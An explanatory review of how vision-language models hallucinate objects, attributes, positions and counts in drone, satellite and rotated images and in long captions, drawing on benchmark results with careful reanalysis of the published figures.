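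These results are out of date, because most of the models are from 2024. Counting in particular has improved a great deal. On the *Object Counting Benchmark*, run by the computer-vision company Roboflow and updated in November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 92.8%, Gemini 4 Neon 92.3% and GPT-6.2 Sol 88.3%. The gaps between possible scores suggest that the test has only about 74 questions. The difference between its scores and those on TDBench also doesn't measure progress, because the difficulty of counting depends on how many objects there are and how large they appear.

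### What the rotations add

If a model were equally accurate in every rotation and its errors in the four rotations were independent, its four-rotation score would be its one-pass score to the fourth power. For Gemini's counting, that would be 0.525⁴, or about 8%, but the actual score was 28.5%. Of the questions each model answered correctly in one pass, the last column shows how many it also got right in the other three rotations.

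| Category | Expected if independent | Observed | Correct answers that held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object presence | 64% | 81.0% | 91% |
| Attributes | 60% | 74.0% | 84% |
| Spatial relations | 46% | 62.0% | 75% |
| Counting | 8% | 28.5% | 54% |
| Fabricated choices | 28% | 52.5% | 72% |

The observed score is well above the expected one in every category, so Gemini tended to get the same questions right or wrong whichever way the image was turned. Objects are presumably easier to count in some images than in others, regardless of orientation.

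Nearly half of Gemini's correct counts failed in at least one other rotation. If Gemini could reliably count the objects in 27% of the questions and had a 34% chance of being right on each attempt at the others, it would score about 52% on one pass and about 28% when it had to be right in all four rotations, close to the observed figures. A model that could rule out one of four answers and guessed among the rest would have roughly that 34% chance. Other explanations also fit, for example that some cars are harder to recognise when they point down the page. But the calculation makes it plausible that Gemini could count reliably in only about a quarter of the questions, half as many as the one-pass score suggests.

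The four-rotation score also affects the question categories differently. The correct answer to "What colour is the car?" stays the same when the image turns, so a model that answers "white" out of habit can be right all four times. The correct answer to a question about left and right changes, so a model that always answers "left" will fail. LLaVA-1.5 scored 34.5% on spatial relations in one pass and zero over four rotations. Across all the models, the average score fell by 30 points for spatial relations, 17 for presence and 18 for attributes. Some of that difference comes from the scoring rule, so it doesn't prove that rotation makes positions harder to see than colours.

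### From answers to captions

TDBench has no matching questions about front-view images. Models of the time scored low on its counting questions, but they might have done just as badly with crowded car parks seen from the pavement. Lane counting would suit a matched test, because a road has the same number of lanes from any viewpoint. *RoadBench*, a benchmark of urban scenes, includes lane counting and uses both satellite images and pictures from in-car cameras. A comparison would be fair if both kinds of picture showed the same roads.

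All 200 counting questions in TDBench use simulated images. The simulator provides an exact vehicle count, so the answers are more reliable than human counts of a crowded street. But rendered cars may be harder to recognize for a model trained on photographs, and the other categories rely mostly on real images. The difference in results between counting and the other categories could therefore be partly due to the simulated images.

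Hou and colleagues ran several open models on a draft of the benchmark and removed every question that all the models answered correctly. This makes the benchmark better at separating models, but it also lowers scores, especially in categories that had many easy questions. Without the filter, the gap between presence and counting scores might have been wider.

Multiple choice also differs from free description in that the model must choose a number, whereas in a caption it can write "several cars". The same model could therefore make frequent counting errors in a question test and few in its captions. However, multiple choice also makes counting easier because the right answer is on the list. A model with only a rough idea of the number can choose 12 over 3 and 40, but would probably write a wrong number if it had to supply one.

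In *UAVBench and UAVIT-1M*, Zhan and Yuan (2026) built a benchmark of about 966,000 samples from the real images in existing drone datasets and tested 11 models on ten tasks. Open models performed worse than closed ones, and the models failed at difficult tasks such as estimating the drone's altitude. Training on 1.24 million drone-image instructions greatly improved the open models, which suggests that they had struggled partly because they were unfamiliar with such images.

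The combined datasets also use different names for the same object. VisDrone uses the label "people", while two other drone collections use "person" and "human". Zhan and Yuan wrote a dictionary of equivalent names and also accepted "vehicle" for a car, bus, truck or van. This is reasonable because "vehicle" is correct for all four, but it gives a vague answer the same credit as a precise one. Requiring the exact class would produce a higher count of object errors for the same answers.

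### Yes/no questions about objects from above

*DDFAV* adapts the yes/no questions of POPE to satellite and drone images. It sorts its 300 test images into three levels by the number of objects and classes in each image. The table covers the version that randomly picks which absent objects to ask about. The rates of false "yes" answers are calculated from the published accuracy and recall.

| Level | Objects per image | Questions with answer "yes" | LLaVA-1.5 accuracy | LLaVA-1.5 false "yes" | InstructBLIP accuracy | InstructBLIP false "yes" |
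|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Up to 5 | 64% | 71.0% | 80% | 74.7% | 24% |
| Medium | 6 to 10 | 49% | 59.9% | 78% | 73.0% | 27% |
| Hard | 11 or more | 41% | 50.3% | 83% | 78.3% | 17% |

LLaVA's accuracy fell by 21 points between the easy and hard levels, mainly because more of the hard questions are about absent objects and LLaVA answers "yes" to nearly everything. The drop isn't evidence that crowded images make it hallucinate more, since it wrongly answered "yes" for about four in five absent objects at every level. InstructBLIP, which answers "yes" less often, was most accurate at the hard level.

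The medium level allows a rough comparison with COCO because the answer to about half its questions is "yes", as in POPE. InstructBLIP's accuracy was as follows, though the two tests may have used different versions of the model.

| Absent objects | COCO photographs | Aerial images, medium level |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 88.7% | 73.0% |
| Popular | 81.4% | 81.4% |
| Adversarial | 74.4% | 71.6% |

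The aerial view seems to lower scores by 16 points, not at all or by 3 points, depending on how the test picks absent objects. Absent objects from the most common classes make hard questions on COCO, because people and chairs would fit most of its scenes, but they can be easy to reject on aerial images. For example, one image in *DDFAV* shows a stadium and tennis courts, and the popular absent objects include a ship and a plane. InstructBLIP may have done well on such questions because the objects were implausible, rather than because it searched the image carefully.

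The images with very small objects come from AI-TOD, where the average object measures 12.8 pixels and 87.7% of objects are smaller than 32 by 32 pixels. The researchers report no separate scores for these images or for small objects, and the three levels differ in the number of objects, not their size. The results therefore do not test whether small size causes object hallucination.

### Satellite images and errors about the whole picture

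Satellites photograph the ground from much further away than drones. Hou and colleagues give the resolution of the finest commercial satellite images as about 0.3 metres per pixel. At that resolution, a car 4.5 metres long spans 15 pixels, and a handbag would cover about one.

*RSHallu* divides errors about objects into errors of existence, attributes and relations. Attributes include number and position, and relations include comparisons, such as which of two buildings has the larger area. It also has a class for errors about the image as a whole, which schemes for ordinary photographs rarely need. An image-attribute error misstates how the image was made, for example its resolution or whether it is in colour. An image-scene error misidentifies the type of place.

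In one example, a model mistook a greyscale satellite image for a colour one and then described farmland in its corner as ten buildings. The researchers think the first mistake contributed to the second, which is plausible but hard to establish from one case. In another example, a model described a railway station as an industrial complex and mentioned "numerous windows along its sides". An overhead view would hardly show the sides of a building, so this detail fits the usual description of a factory better than it fits the image.

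The benchmark has 2,023 open-ended questions. For each of seven models, experts scored 300 randomly chosen answers. An answer got 1 if it contained no hallucination, 0 if it clearly contained one, and 0.5 if the expert could not decide, for example because the image resolution was too low. The table gives the average scores as percentages, and higher is better. The last four models in the table had special training on satellite and aerial images.

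| Model | Existence | Object attributes | Relations | Image attributes | Scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 56.0 | 48.6 | 53.6 | 37.5 | 84.6 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 86.6 | 51.7 | 75.0 | 16.7 | 82.0 |
| Qwen2-VL | 74.3 | 57.5 | 68.2 | 61.1 | 79.4 |
| GeoChat | 41.7 | 37.5 | 48.3 | 75.0 | 54.6 |
| LHRS-Bot | 43.5 | 29.0 | 42.4 | 16.7 | 42.1 |
| LHRS-Bot-Nova | 79.5 | 48.5 | 54.2 | 72.7 | 87.0 |
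| VHM | 75.2 | 48.5 | 80.0 | 91.3 | 81.3 |

Of the three types of object error, all seven models scored lowest on attributes, on average 19 points below existence. None of the four specialised models did better on object attributes than the three general ones, so special training did not remove this weakness. Three of the four did better on image attributes than every general model. It seems easier to teach a model what a greyscale satellite image is than how to get the colours, positions and numbers of small objects right. But the models also differ in design, and GeoChat and VHM build on LLaVA, so training is not the only possible reason.

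The figures for image attributes are rough. Judging by the fractions in the automatic scores, only 144 of the 2,023 questions concern image attributes, so a random sample of 300 would contain about 21 of them. It would also contain about 31 questions on relations, 127 on existence and 96 on object attributes. The gap between existence and object attributes is therefore much better supported than the exact scores for relations or image attributes.

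### How the judge and the wording changed the profile

The researchers also had two automatic judges score the answers to all 2,023 questions. One was Qwen-VL-Max, a large model that was given the correct answers. The other was a small model they had trained to check answers without seeing the correct ones. The experts found that all seven models did worst on object attributes. In Qwen-VL-Max's scores, five models did worst on attributes and two on relations, often by narrow margins. In the small judge's scores, all seven did worst on relations.

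The small judge was also far too lenient about some types. It rated 85% of LLaVA's answers on image attributes as free of hallucination, while the experts rated 37.5% that way. Differences in the sample of questions can explain only a little of this gap. A researcher who used the small judge alone would have concluded that satellite images mainly cause hallucinations about relations.

Many questions in *RSHallu* are deliberately misleading, for example by asking for the position of a ship when there is none. The researchers tried warning the models that a question might mention things that do not exist, and having a model write a one-sentence description before answering. With both measures, LLaVA's score on existence rose from 66.0% to 82.9% according to Qwen-VL-Max, cutting its errors by about half. Its score on object attributes rose only from 35.2% to 40.6%.

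Many of LLaVA's existence errors therefore came from accepting the question's premise rather than from misreading the image. Ordinary captioning has no such premise, so a misleading question can make object hallucination look more common than it would be in captions. Captions have other sources of error, though, such as the model's earlier sentences.

### Errors in the training data

Models can also learn hallucinations from their training data. Detailed human descriptions of satellite images are scarce, so researchers often train a small model on questions and answers written by a larger one. For *DDFAV*, GPT-4o wrote eight question-and-answer pairs for each image, including a detailed caption, and people checked and corrected them. Only 37 of the 1,755 training images come from AI-TOD, which the researchers added for its small objects.

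The training set in *RSHallu* has 30,000 pairs written by Qwen-VL-Max. The researchers gave the model each image and a detailed caption by human experts. They checked 100 pairs and found 86 correct answers. With a sample of that size, the share of wrong answers in the full set could be anywhere from about 9% to 22%, or roughly 2,600 to 6,600 pairs. In a separate set for training the small judge, 92 of 100 pairs were correct.

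For most question types in the judge's set, Qwen-VL-Max was given only the human caption, not the image. The researchers reasoned that a model attends less to the image when it generates a long text, so withholding the image could prevent some errors. This did not work for relations, because the captions seldom mentioned relative positions or comparisons. Qwen-VL-Max needed the image for those, so the pairs about relations may contain more hallucinations than the others. The check of 100 pairs does not include a separate figure for them.

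Training on imperfect data still helped. After Qwen2-VL had trained on the 30,000 pairs, Qwen-VL-Max gave it these scores:

| Type | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | 82.4% | 87.7% |
| Object attributes | 58.6% | 62.5% |
| Relations | 58.0% | 71.7% |
| Image attributes | 61.8% | 90.3% |
| Scene | 78.1% | 77.5% |

The score for object attributes rose by only 4 points and ended up the lowest of all the types. Possible reasons include wrong answers in the training data and objects too small to show their properties. The same model family generated the training data and judged the results, so some of the improvement may come from Qwen2-VL learning to answer in a style that the judge scored higher.

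### Where the drone and satellite results agree

The attribute results for drone and satellite images are not directly comparable, because *RSHallu* counts position and number as attributes and TDBench tests them separately. Most models in TDBench did better on attributes than on object presence, while all seven models in *RSHallu* did worse on attributes than on existence.

Averaging the TDBench one-pass scores for attributes, grid location and counting gives a rough equivalent of the broader attribute class in *RSHallu*. The 16 models average 55% on this combined class and 65% on presence, and 14 of them score lower on the combined class. Weighting the three scores equally is an assumption, since *RSHallu* does not report how many of its attribute questions concern colour, position or number. Under that assumption, the drone and satellite results agree that models are more accurate about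 whether an object is present than about its properties, location and number. In the drone results, the models are weak mostly at counting and location rather than at colour or material.

The agreement does not extend to relations. On the drone images, most models found spatial relations harder than object presence, but two of the seven models in *RSHallu* did better on relations than on object presence. The relation questions in *RSHallu* cover size as well as position, and each expert score for relations comes from only about 31 answers.

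The shared pattern also appears in ordinary photographs, not only in views from above. On the photographs in AMBER, LLaVA-1.5 did worse on attributes, a category that includes number in that benchmark, than on objects.

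## Experiments that change height, object size and rotation

This pattern also appears in ordinary photographs, so the view from above may not be the cause. Aerial images have small objects, unfamiliar angles, objects that point in any direction, and surroundings that offer fewer familiar clues. Changing one of these without affecting the others is hard, but several experiments come close.

### Height

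Hou and colleagues used the driving simulator CARLA to photograph identical scenes from above at heights of 5 to 150 metres, keeping the field of view and image size the same. In these images, models detected bicycles and motorcycles best from 5 metres, cars from 10 metres, and trucks and buses from 15 metres. Accuracy generally fell at greater heights.

The table shows roughly how large the vehicles would look, assuming typical vehicle sizes, a 90-degree field of view and a picture 512 pixels wide.

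| Vehicle | Best height | Length at best height | Share of picture | Length at 150 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 5 m | 115 pixels | 1.7% | 3 pixels |
| Car | 10 m | 136 pixels | 2.8% | 8 pixels |
| Bus | 15 m | 256 pixels | 5.2% | 21 pixels |

The camera looks down on the roof from every height, so the unfamiliar angle can't explain the decline. Raising the camera makes the vehicles look smaller, but it also brings more of the surroundings into the picture. Hou and colleagues did not test heights below 5 metres, so models might detect bicycles even better from closer up.

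The camera probably needs to be higher for larger vehicles because otherwise they don't fit in the picture. With a 90-degree field of view, a camera 5 metres above the ground would capture only about 4 metres of the roof of a bus 3 metres high, or a third of its length. Hou and colleagues separately tested how cutting off part of an object affects accuracy. They moved a square crop until part of the object lay outside it, while keeping the crop's area at 25, 50 or 100 times that of the object. Accuracy stayed at about 90% or more as long as at least 60% of the object was visible, or 70% with the largest crop, which is well above the third of the bus that the camera would capture.

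A camera pointing straight down also hides most clues to height. In another test, Hou and colleagues asked models to compare the heights of buildings and trees and to decide whether a car was on a road or an overpass. DeepSeek did very well at picking the tallest object but poorly at ranking several by height. The test has no matching ground-level pictures, so it doesn't show how much of the difficulty comes from the overhead view.

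### Object size

Hou and colleagues cropped images so that a small object, such as a tyre, filled more of the picture without the camera moving. GPT-4o detected objects best when they filled about 0.8% of the picture, and open models did best at 2 to 4%. Accuracy fell for all four models when objects filled more than 6%.

Cropping makes an object fill more of the picture but adds no detail. An object 20 pixels square fills 0.8% of a square crop 224 pixels wide and 6% of one 82 pixels wide. The smaller crop gives the model a coarse picture with few surroundings, and the test does not show which of these lowers accuracy. The test may also exaggerate the benefit of cropping, because Hou and colleagues chose images on which all the models had done badly, and some of those failures would probably have disappeared after any change of framing.

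These tests cover only detection. *Understanding Visual Detail Hallucinations of Large Vision-Language Models*, by Sun, Liang and colleagues, compares types of error using yes/no questions about COCO photographs, with one set for small objects and one for regular objects. Small objects are those whose box covers less than 1,024 pixels, or 32 by 32. Each set has 3,000 questions about existence, 100 about colour and 400 about position. The table shows the average accuracy of the 11 models tested.

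| Type | Regular objects | Small objects | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | 88% | 73% | 15 |
| Colour | 81% | 65% | 16 |
| Position | 68% | 60% | 8 |

Models do worse on all three question types when objects are small. They lose 38% of their advantage over guessing on existence, 52% on colour and 45% on position, but these differences are too uncertain to rank the types, especially with only 100 colour questions. Position seems the least affected in raw accuracy, but models were already closer to the 50% that guessing would give. Most COCO images are probably front-view, so the drop doesn't depend on an unfamiliar camera angle. However, small objects in such photographs are often distant or partly hidden, which may explain some of the drop.

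Most of the extra errors about existence were missed objects, not invented ones. Judging by the published accuracy and recall, the models missed 37% of the small objects and 10% of the regular ones. They wrongly answered "yes" about 16% of the absent objects in the small-object set and 14% in the regular set. GPT-4o's false "yes" answers rose more, from 11% in the regular set to 19% in the small-object set. In a caption, a missed object is an omission unless the model calls it something else. Small size may therefore cause fewer object hallucinations than the accuracy scores suggest, but these questions can't confirm this because an absent object has no size.

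Some colour errors also begin when the model fails to detect an object. Sun, Liang and colleagues told Qwen-VL-Max to locate each object before judging its colour, and in over 40% of cases it replied that it could not detect the object. Without that instruction, it had answered "no" to 95% of the same questions, apparently rejecting the suggested colour without finding the object. When writing a caption, the model might leave such an object out.

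Enlarging the whole image gives an object more patches without adding detail or removing the surroundings. When Sun, Liang and colleagues enlarged images by a factor of two for Qwen2-VL, which can process images at different resolutions, its accuracy on small objects rose from 72.3% to 75.1% for existence and from 64.5% to 70.0% for position. Across 16 scaling factors from 0.5 to 2, both accuracies tended to rise with image size. Accuracy on colour showed no clear trend, but with so few questions, chance could hide a change of several points. LLaVA-1.5 did not benefit, because it resizes every image to a fixed size.

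Having too few patches therefore contributes to the problem, but apparently only slightly for existence errors. Qwen2-VL was still 15 points less accurate on enlarged small objects than on regular objects that had not been enlarged. A shortage of small objects in training is probably not the main cause either, since Sun, Liang and colleagues found many of them in LLaVA-1.5's training images. But few of those images probably show small objects from directly above, so unfamiliarity with that view could still matter for drone images.

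### Rotation

Rotating a top-down image is realistic because a drone turning on the spot would rotate the view in the same way. Rotating a street photograph by 90 degrees makes trees and people appear sideways. Someone could take that picture by holding the camera on its side, but models have probably seen few like it. Rotating an oblique aerial image has the same problem, because turning the drone would show a different part of the scene rather than rotate the image.

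In TDBench, the four-rotation rule lowered scores on questions about an object's place in a grid by 27 points on average, nearly as much as on questions about spatial relations. Counting scores fell by 20 points. Because the score combines all four rotations, these losses show how unstable the answers are across rotations but don't show that one orientation is harder than another.

*When Relations Break* (Shin, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) tested models on rotated images from three existing sets of questions about relations between objects. The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after rotating the images 90 degrees clockwise.

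| Questions | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reefknot, yes/no | 76.6 → 73.0 | 75.4 → 71.7 | 72.3 → 65.2 |
| Reefknot, multiple choice | 88.5 → 82.6 | 86.1 → 80.9 | 80.1 → 73.3 |
| R-Bench, yes/no | 80.2 → 78.5 | 76.0 → 48.9 | 79.7 → 72.7 |
| MMRel, yes/no | 89.8 → 58.8 | 90.9 → 53.3 | 64.0 → 30.5 |

Accuracy fell in every case, by between 2 and 38 points. The scoring may partly explain the largest losses, because Shin and colleagues used the original answers and describe no adjustment for the rotation. If a cup is to the left of a bowl, a clockwise rotation puts it above the bowl. A model that then says the cup is not on the left describes the rotated picture correctly but is marked wrong. Shin and colleagues argue that people mentally turn such a picture upright and infer the same relations. But Claude's 30.5% accuracy on MMRel is far below the 50% expected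 from guessing, which suggests that it often judged directions as they appeared in the rotated picture.

On R-Bench, Gemini lost 27 points and GPT-5.1 lost only 2, although both answered the same questions. Either Gemini had more trouble with rotated scenes, or the two models interpreted directions differently. Five open models lost 0 to 6 points, with almost the same results for clockwise and counterclockwise rotation. DeepSeek-Janus, the only one that lost nothing, scored exactly 64.66% all three times, so it may have given the same answer to every question.

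Telling GPT-5.1 about the rotation made little difference on Reefknot, but turning the images upright brought its accuracy to within about 0.5 points of the original on every type of question. A small program identified the correct orientation for over 99% of the images. This doesn't work for top-down images, which have no upright position. Turning them all so that north is at the top would make compass directions consistent, but cars would still point in every direction.

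Shin and colleagues also blurred, pixelated and otherwise degraded the images, which removes detail but keeps the scene, viewpoint and object size the same. On Reefknot's multiple-choice questions, GPT-5.1 lost 9 to 12 points on perceptual relations, such as orientation, but only 3 to 4 points on actions and interactions. On the yes/no questions, it lost 2 to 3 points on perceptual relations and 3 to 6 on actions and interactions. The type of relation more affected by lost detail therefore depends on the form of the question.

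Shin and colleagues report that damaging the images lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy on R-Bench by 9 to 12 points, but they appear to have subtracted from its original accuracy on MMRel (89.83%) instead of on R-Bench (80.15%). Measured from the R-Bench figure, three of the four kinds of damage changed accuracy by less than a point, and stronger colour saturation lowered it by 2 points. On MMRel, the damage lowered accuracy by 3 to 4 points, and restoring the images recovered more than half of that loss.

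### The same scene from different viewpoints

In *3DSRBench*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2024) rendered simulated scenes from two viewpoints and asked the same spatial question about both pictures. One camera was upright at the height of a person. The other was tilted steeply or sideways, close to the ground, or high up. People could still answer the questions easily, so the objects were not too small or hidden.

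All ten models did worse from the unusual viewpoints, and their average accuracy fell from 47% to 40%. Accuracy fell by 12 points on questions about location (such as whether two objects are close together), 9 on which object is higher, 6 on orientation and 3 on relations among several objects. Orientation had less room to fall, since models averaged only 28% on it from the ordinary viewpoint. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 59.9% to 49.5%, a relative loss of 17%, although Ma and colleagues report it as 32%. The unusual views combine changes in tilt, rotation and height, so the results show that an unfamiliar view can cause spatial errors but not which of these changes is responsible.

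Newer models are also sensitive to viewpoint. In *RSLiveBench-UAV*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) photographed the same real vehicles from several heights and angles. GPT-6-Astra's average score was 15.8 points lower at 80 to 120 metres than at 40 metres or below. It was 11.8 points lower with the camera pointing straight down than at 30 degrees below the horizontal. Ten of the 12 models in this analysis did worse at the highest range of heights than at the lowest, and all 12 did worse on straight-down photographs than on those taken at 30 degrees.

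These averages combine eight tasks. Naming a vehicle's make and model resembles captioning, but estimating the camera's location or the hour of the day does not. The highest group has only nine questions on comparing distances, so a single answer to one of them can shift its average by about a point. Zhou and colleagues left counting out of the averages, but they have counting questions from every height group and could use their existing results to check whether count errors increase with height.

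In *Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning Embedded in Aerial Vehicle Imagery* (2025), all 14 models did worst with the camera at 45 degrees. Half did best with the camera pointing straight down, and half with it at 60 degrees. These results conflict with a steady decline in performance as the camera tilts down, but the questions also require calculation, and the models are older.

*AeroGround* (2026) pairs ground-level and aerial images. Average accuracy was nearly the same with top-down aerial images (35.3%) as with those taken at a slant (35.8%). Among the slanted images, the viewing side made a larger difference, with 36.7% accuracy when they showed the scene from the same side as the ground camera and 33.1% from the opposite side. Because the questions require models to combine both views, these scores do not compare performance on the ground with performance from the air.

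Comparisons of error types across viewpoints must also account for what each camera can see. In *AirCopBench*, Zha, Fan and colleagues give models simultaneous pictures from several drones. In one example, one drone sees 5 cars and another sees 13. A model could miscount more often in the second picture just because it contains more cars. Zha and colleagues report scores by task but not by viewpoint. None of these experiments gives separate rates of object, attribute, spatial and count errors for the same scene from the ground and from above.

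### Which errors follow size and which follow orientation

Object size is most clearly linked to missed objects. Models miss small objects more often, even in ordinary photographs, and giving them more image patches reduces these misses. The evidence that small size makes models invent objects is much weaker. Small size is more likely to make them misname real objects, such as calling a car that looks small in the image a truck, but yes/no questions about absent objects don't test for that.

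Spatial errors depend on both object size and orientation. Enlarging the image closed 5.5 points of the 8.5-point gap between Qwen2-VL's accuracy on small and regular objects. Unusual viewpoints cause spatial errors even when the objects are easy to see, and more reasoning can reduce some of these. Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-6-Astra for the drone's direction and elevation as seen from a particular vehicle. With the same pictures, its score rose from 57 out of 100 at the lowest reasoning setting to 77 at the highest. Many of its errors at the lowest setting must therefore have come from mistakes in working out the geometry rather than from failing to see the vehicle.

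A model's answers about colour should depend more on object size than on orientation, since a red car stays red however the image is turned. The results for small objects fit this, but they come from few questions and include objects the model never found. In TDBench, answers about attributes were also about as unstable under rotation as answers about presence, so orientation may still affect how well a model recognises the object.

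There is no good test of how object size affects count errors. Raising a camera from 10 to 100 metres makes each car about a tenth as long in the picture, but it also brings about 100 times as much ground into view, usually with more cars to count. A better test would keep the number of cars the same by enlarging and shrinking the same image, as Sun, Liang and colleagues did for existence, colour and position.

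## Where errors fall in short and long captions

Lengthening a caption, like raising a camera, changes several things at once: the number of claims, the amount of text before each claim, and often the size of the objects described. Most of the evidence comes from looking at where errors fall in ordinary captions or from comparing captions written for a short and a long prompt. Nearly all of it concerns invented objects.

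### Relative position

Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, introduced the usual measure of where an error falls. They divide the position of the object's word by the length of the caption:

$$\text{relative position}=\frac{\text{index of the word}}{\text{number of words in the caption}}$$

For "motorcycles" in the drone caption of the busy street, this gives 55/114, or 0.48.

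Dividing a word's position by the caption's length puts short and long captions on the same scale, but it treats word 10 of 20 like word 100 of 200, which has about ten times as much text before it. Counting words from the start keeps that difference. However, only long captions have late words, and long captions may have more errors throughout. Suppose half of a model's captions had 50 words and a 5% error rate, and the other half had 150 words and a 15% error rate. Even if position made no difference within any caption, the combined error rate would rise from 10% to 15% after word 50.

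### Whether errors come late

Zhou, Cui and colleagues found that invented objects were concentrated towards the end of captions. Zheng and colleagues found the same pattern in captions that LLaVA-1.5, Qwen-VL-Chat and MiniGPT-4 generated for 500 COCO images. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also reports this pattern, and shows that real objects became less common as captions went on.

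Such studies often plot the positions of invented and real objects as two separate curves, which do not directly give an error rate. A peak in invented objects near the end of captions does not by itself show a higher error rate there, because real objects may peak there too. Suppose a model mentions 100 objects, 20 of them invented. If the last fifth of its captions contains 30% of the invented objects and 15% of the real ones, that is 6 invented and 12 real, an error rate of 33%. If the first fifth contains 10% of the invented objects and 25% of the real ones, that is 2 invented and 20 real, an error rate of 9%.

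Labeling errors can also affect the curves. Peng and colleagues' method classifies an object as hallucinated if two object detectors both fail to find it. Detectors are worse at finding small objects, so some of the objects labeled as hallucinated near the end of a caption may be real but small.

Sun and colleagues used M-HalDetect, a dataset of 16,000 InstructBLIP captions in which people marked each passage as accurate, inaccurate, subjective analysis or unsure. Inaccurate passages were mostly in the later parts of captions. Human labels are stronger evidence than a script's word matches, but Sun and colleagues plotted positions counted from the start of each caption, so differences between short and long captions may explain some of the rise in errors.

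Studies disagree about where in a caption errors are most common. In *Seeing is Believing*, Deng, Chen and Hooi (2024) found that later sentences were more prone to hallucination in captions that three models wrote for COCO images. In HalDec-Bench, whose labels cover all types of error, Saito and colleagues found the most incorrect sentences in the second to fourth positions and fewer after the sixth. They suggest that the first sentence gives an overview and late sentences are often closing remarks, so neither contains much detail.

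A closing sentence can be less likely to contain an error just because it makes fewer claims, even if each claim is more likely to be wrong. If each claim has a 5% chance of being wrong, a sentence with three claims has a 14% chance of containing an error. A closing sentence with only one claim would have a 10% chance of containing an error even if that claim were twice as likely to be wrong.

Most of the evidence for late errors comes from models released in 2023, while HalDec-Bench includes GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro. Their captions average about five sentences, so they provide little evidence about what happens after the sixth sentence. There is better evidence that captions are most reliable at the beginning than that they are least reliable at the end.

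Late errors can also be harder to detect automatically. *Toward Robust Hyper-Detailed Image Captioning* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) tested two common warning signs of invented objects on very detailed LLaVA-NeXT captions whose objects people had labelled. The signs were a low probability for the object's word and the object's absence from most of 40 other captions of the same image. Neither could identify invented objects after the 192nd token, so a study that relied on either could miss late errors. Asking the model about each object separately worked better overall, with an AUROC of 81.4%, compared with 57.5% for word probability and 73.5% for repeated captions.

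### Short and long prompts on the same images

*Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tested two older models on the COCO test images with two short and two long prompts. The table shows the results per object (CHAIRi) and per caption (CHAIRs).

| Prompt asks for | InstructBLIP, CHAIRi | InstructBLIP, CHAIRs | mPLUG-Owl, CHAIRi | mPLUG-Owl, CHAIRs |
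|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short caption | 2.4% | 3.1% | 22.8% | 60.6% |
| Summary | 5.0% | 6.5% | 23.0% | 61.3% |
| Detailed description | 27.0% | 60.9% | 26.0% | 71.4% |
| Detailed summary | 25.8% | 59.1% | 24.3% | 66.3% |

Nguyen and colleagues describe InstructBLIP's increase as around tenfold, but the exact factor depends on the score and the prompts. From the short caption to the detailed description, the rate rose 11-fold per object and 19-fold per caption. Between the two kinds of summary, it rose 5-fold per object and 9-fold per caption.

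Longer captions make more claims, which can explain some of the rise per caption, from 3.1% to 60.9%, but not the rise per object. Nguyen and colleagues do not give caption lengths, but in another test InstructBLIP's detailed captions mentioned about 8 objects. If errors were independent and each mention had the short-caption error rate of 2.4%, about 18% of captions with 8 mentions would contain an invented object. Captions would need 38 mentions to reach 60.9%. More claims would therefore account for roughly a quarter of the rise. For the summaries, the same calculation gives 33%, which would account for about half of the rise.

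mPLUG-Owl changed much less, perhaps because its "short" captions were already long. The wording of a prompt is a poor substitute for measuring what the model wrote, as InstructBLIP's equally short captions in the tests by Li and colleagues also show.

*HallE-Control* (Zhai, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the other paper that tested InstructBLIP, does report caption lengths. In a standard CHAIR test, InstructBLIP's captions averaged 2.3 words and 0.8 objects, and 1.7% of the objects were invented. In the paper's own test of detailed captions, they averaged 108 words and 8 objects, and 22.3% of the objects were invented. The share of captions with an invented object rose from 1.4% to 72%. If the error rate per object had stayed at 1.7%, captions with 8 objects would have raised that share to only about 13%. The two tests used different images and scoring methods, so part of the gap may not be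 due to length. Still, the results match Nguyen and colleagues' finding that InstructBLIP's error rate per object is much higher in long captions.

Longer captions do not always have a higher rate per object. Zhai and colleagues also trained LLaVA on three sets of instructions and had each version describe 100 images in detail:

| Training examples | Words per caption | Objects per caption | Invented, per object | Captions with an invented object | Coverage |
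|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 92 | 9.2 | 19.7% | 72% | 32.7% |
| 158,000 | 110 | 9.3 | 25.3% | 82% | 33.6% |
| 2.4 million | 297 | 18.1 | 23.3% | 87% | 47.5% |

The version with the largest training set wrote captions nearly three times as long as those from the version trained on 158,000 examples and named about twice as many objects, but its error rate per object was no higher. Its captions still contained more invented objects, about 4.2 per caption instead of 2.4, along with twice as many real ones. This shows that 300-word captions need not have a higher error rate per object than 100-word captions, but because the training data differed, it does not show what would happen if one model wrote more.

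Differences between models can also affect hallucination rates more than response length does. Han and colleagues found that rates generally rose as responses got longer, but their improved version of LLaVA-NeXT had a lower rate at 80% of the maximum length than the original had at 40%.

### Whether details cause more hallucinations

*Do More Details Always Introduce More Hallucinations in LVLM-based Image Captioning?* (Feng, Tang and colleagues, 2024) sets out both sides of a debate about these results. Its central distinction is between a model making more mistakes because its caption says more and making mistakes at a higher rate when it describes details.

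One side argues that details carry a higher risk. Besides the evidence on late errors, Feng and colleagues offer data on object size. They had models caption 500 images from Visual Genome, which has dense labels and bounding boxes, and matched the objects in the captions to the boxes. Objects mentioned later in a caption were smaller on average.

Position and detail therefore change together. An error near the end could come from the amount of text before it, the difficulty of seeing a small object, or both. Comparing early and late mentions of objects of the same size would separate the two causes for misnamed objects, but not for invented ones, which have no size in the picture. Another option is to change the order of description. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* reports that LLaVA's hallucinations appeared earlier when it was asked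 to describe the smallest objects first, as expected if detail matters apart from position.

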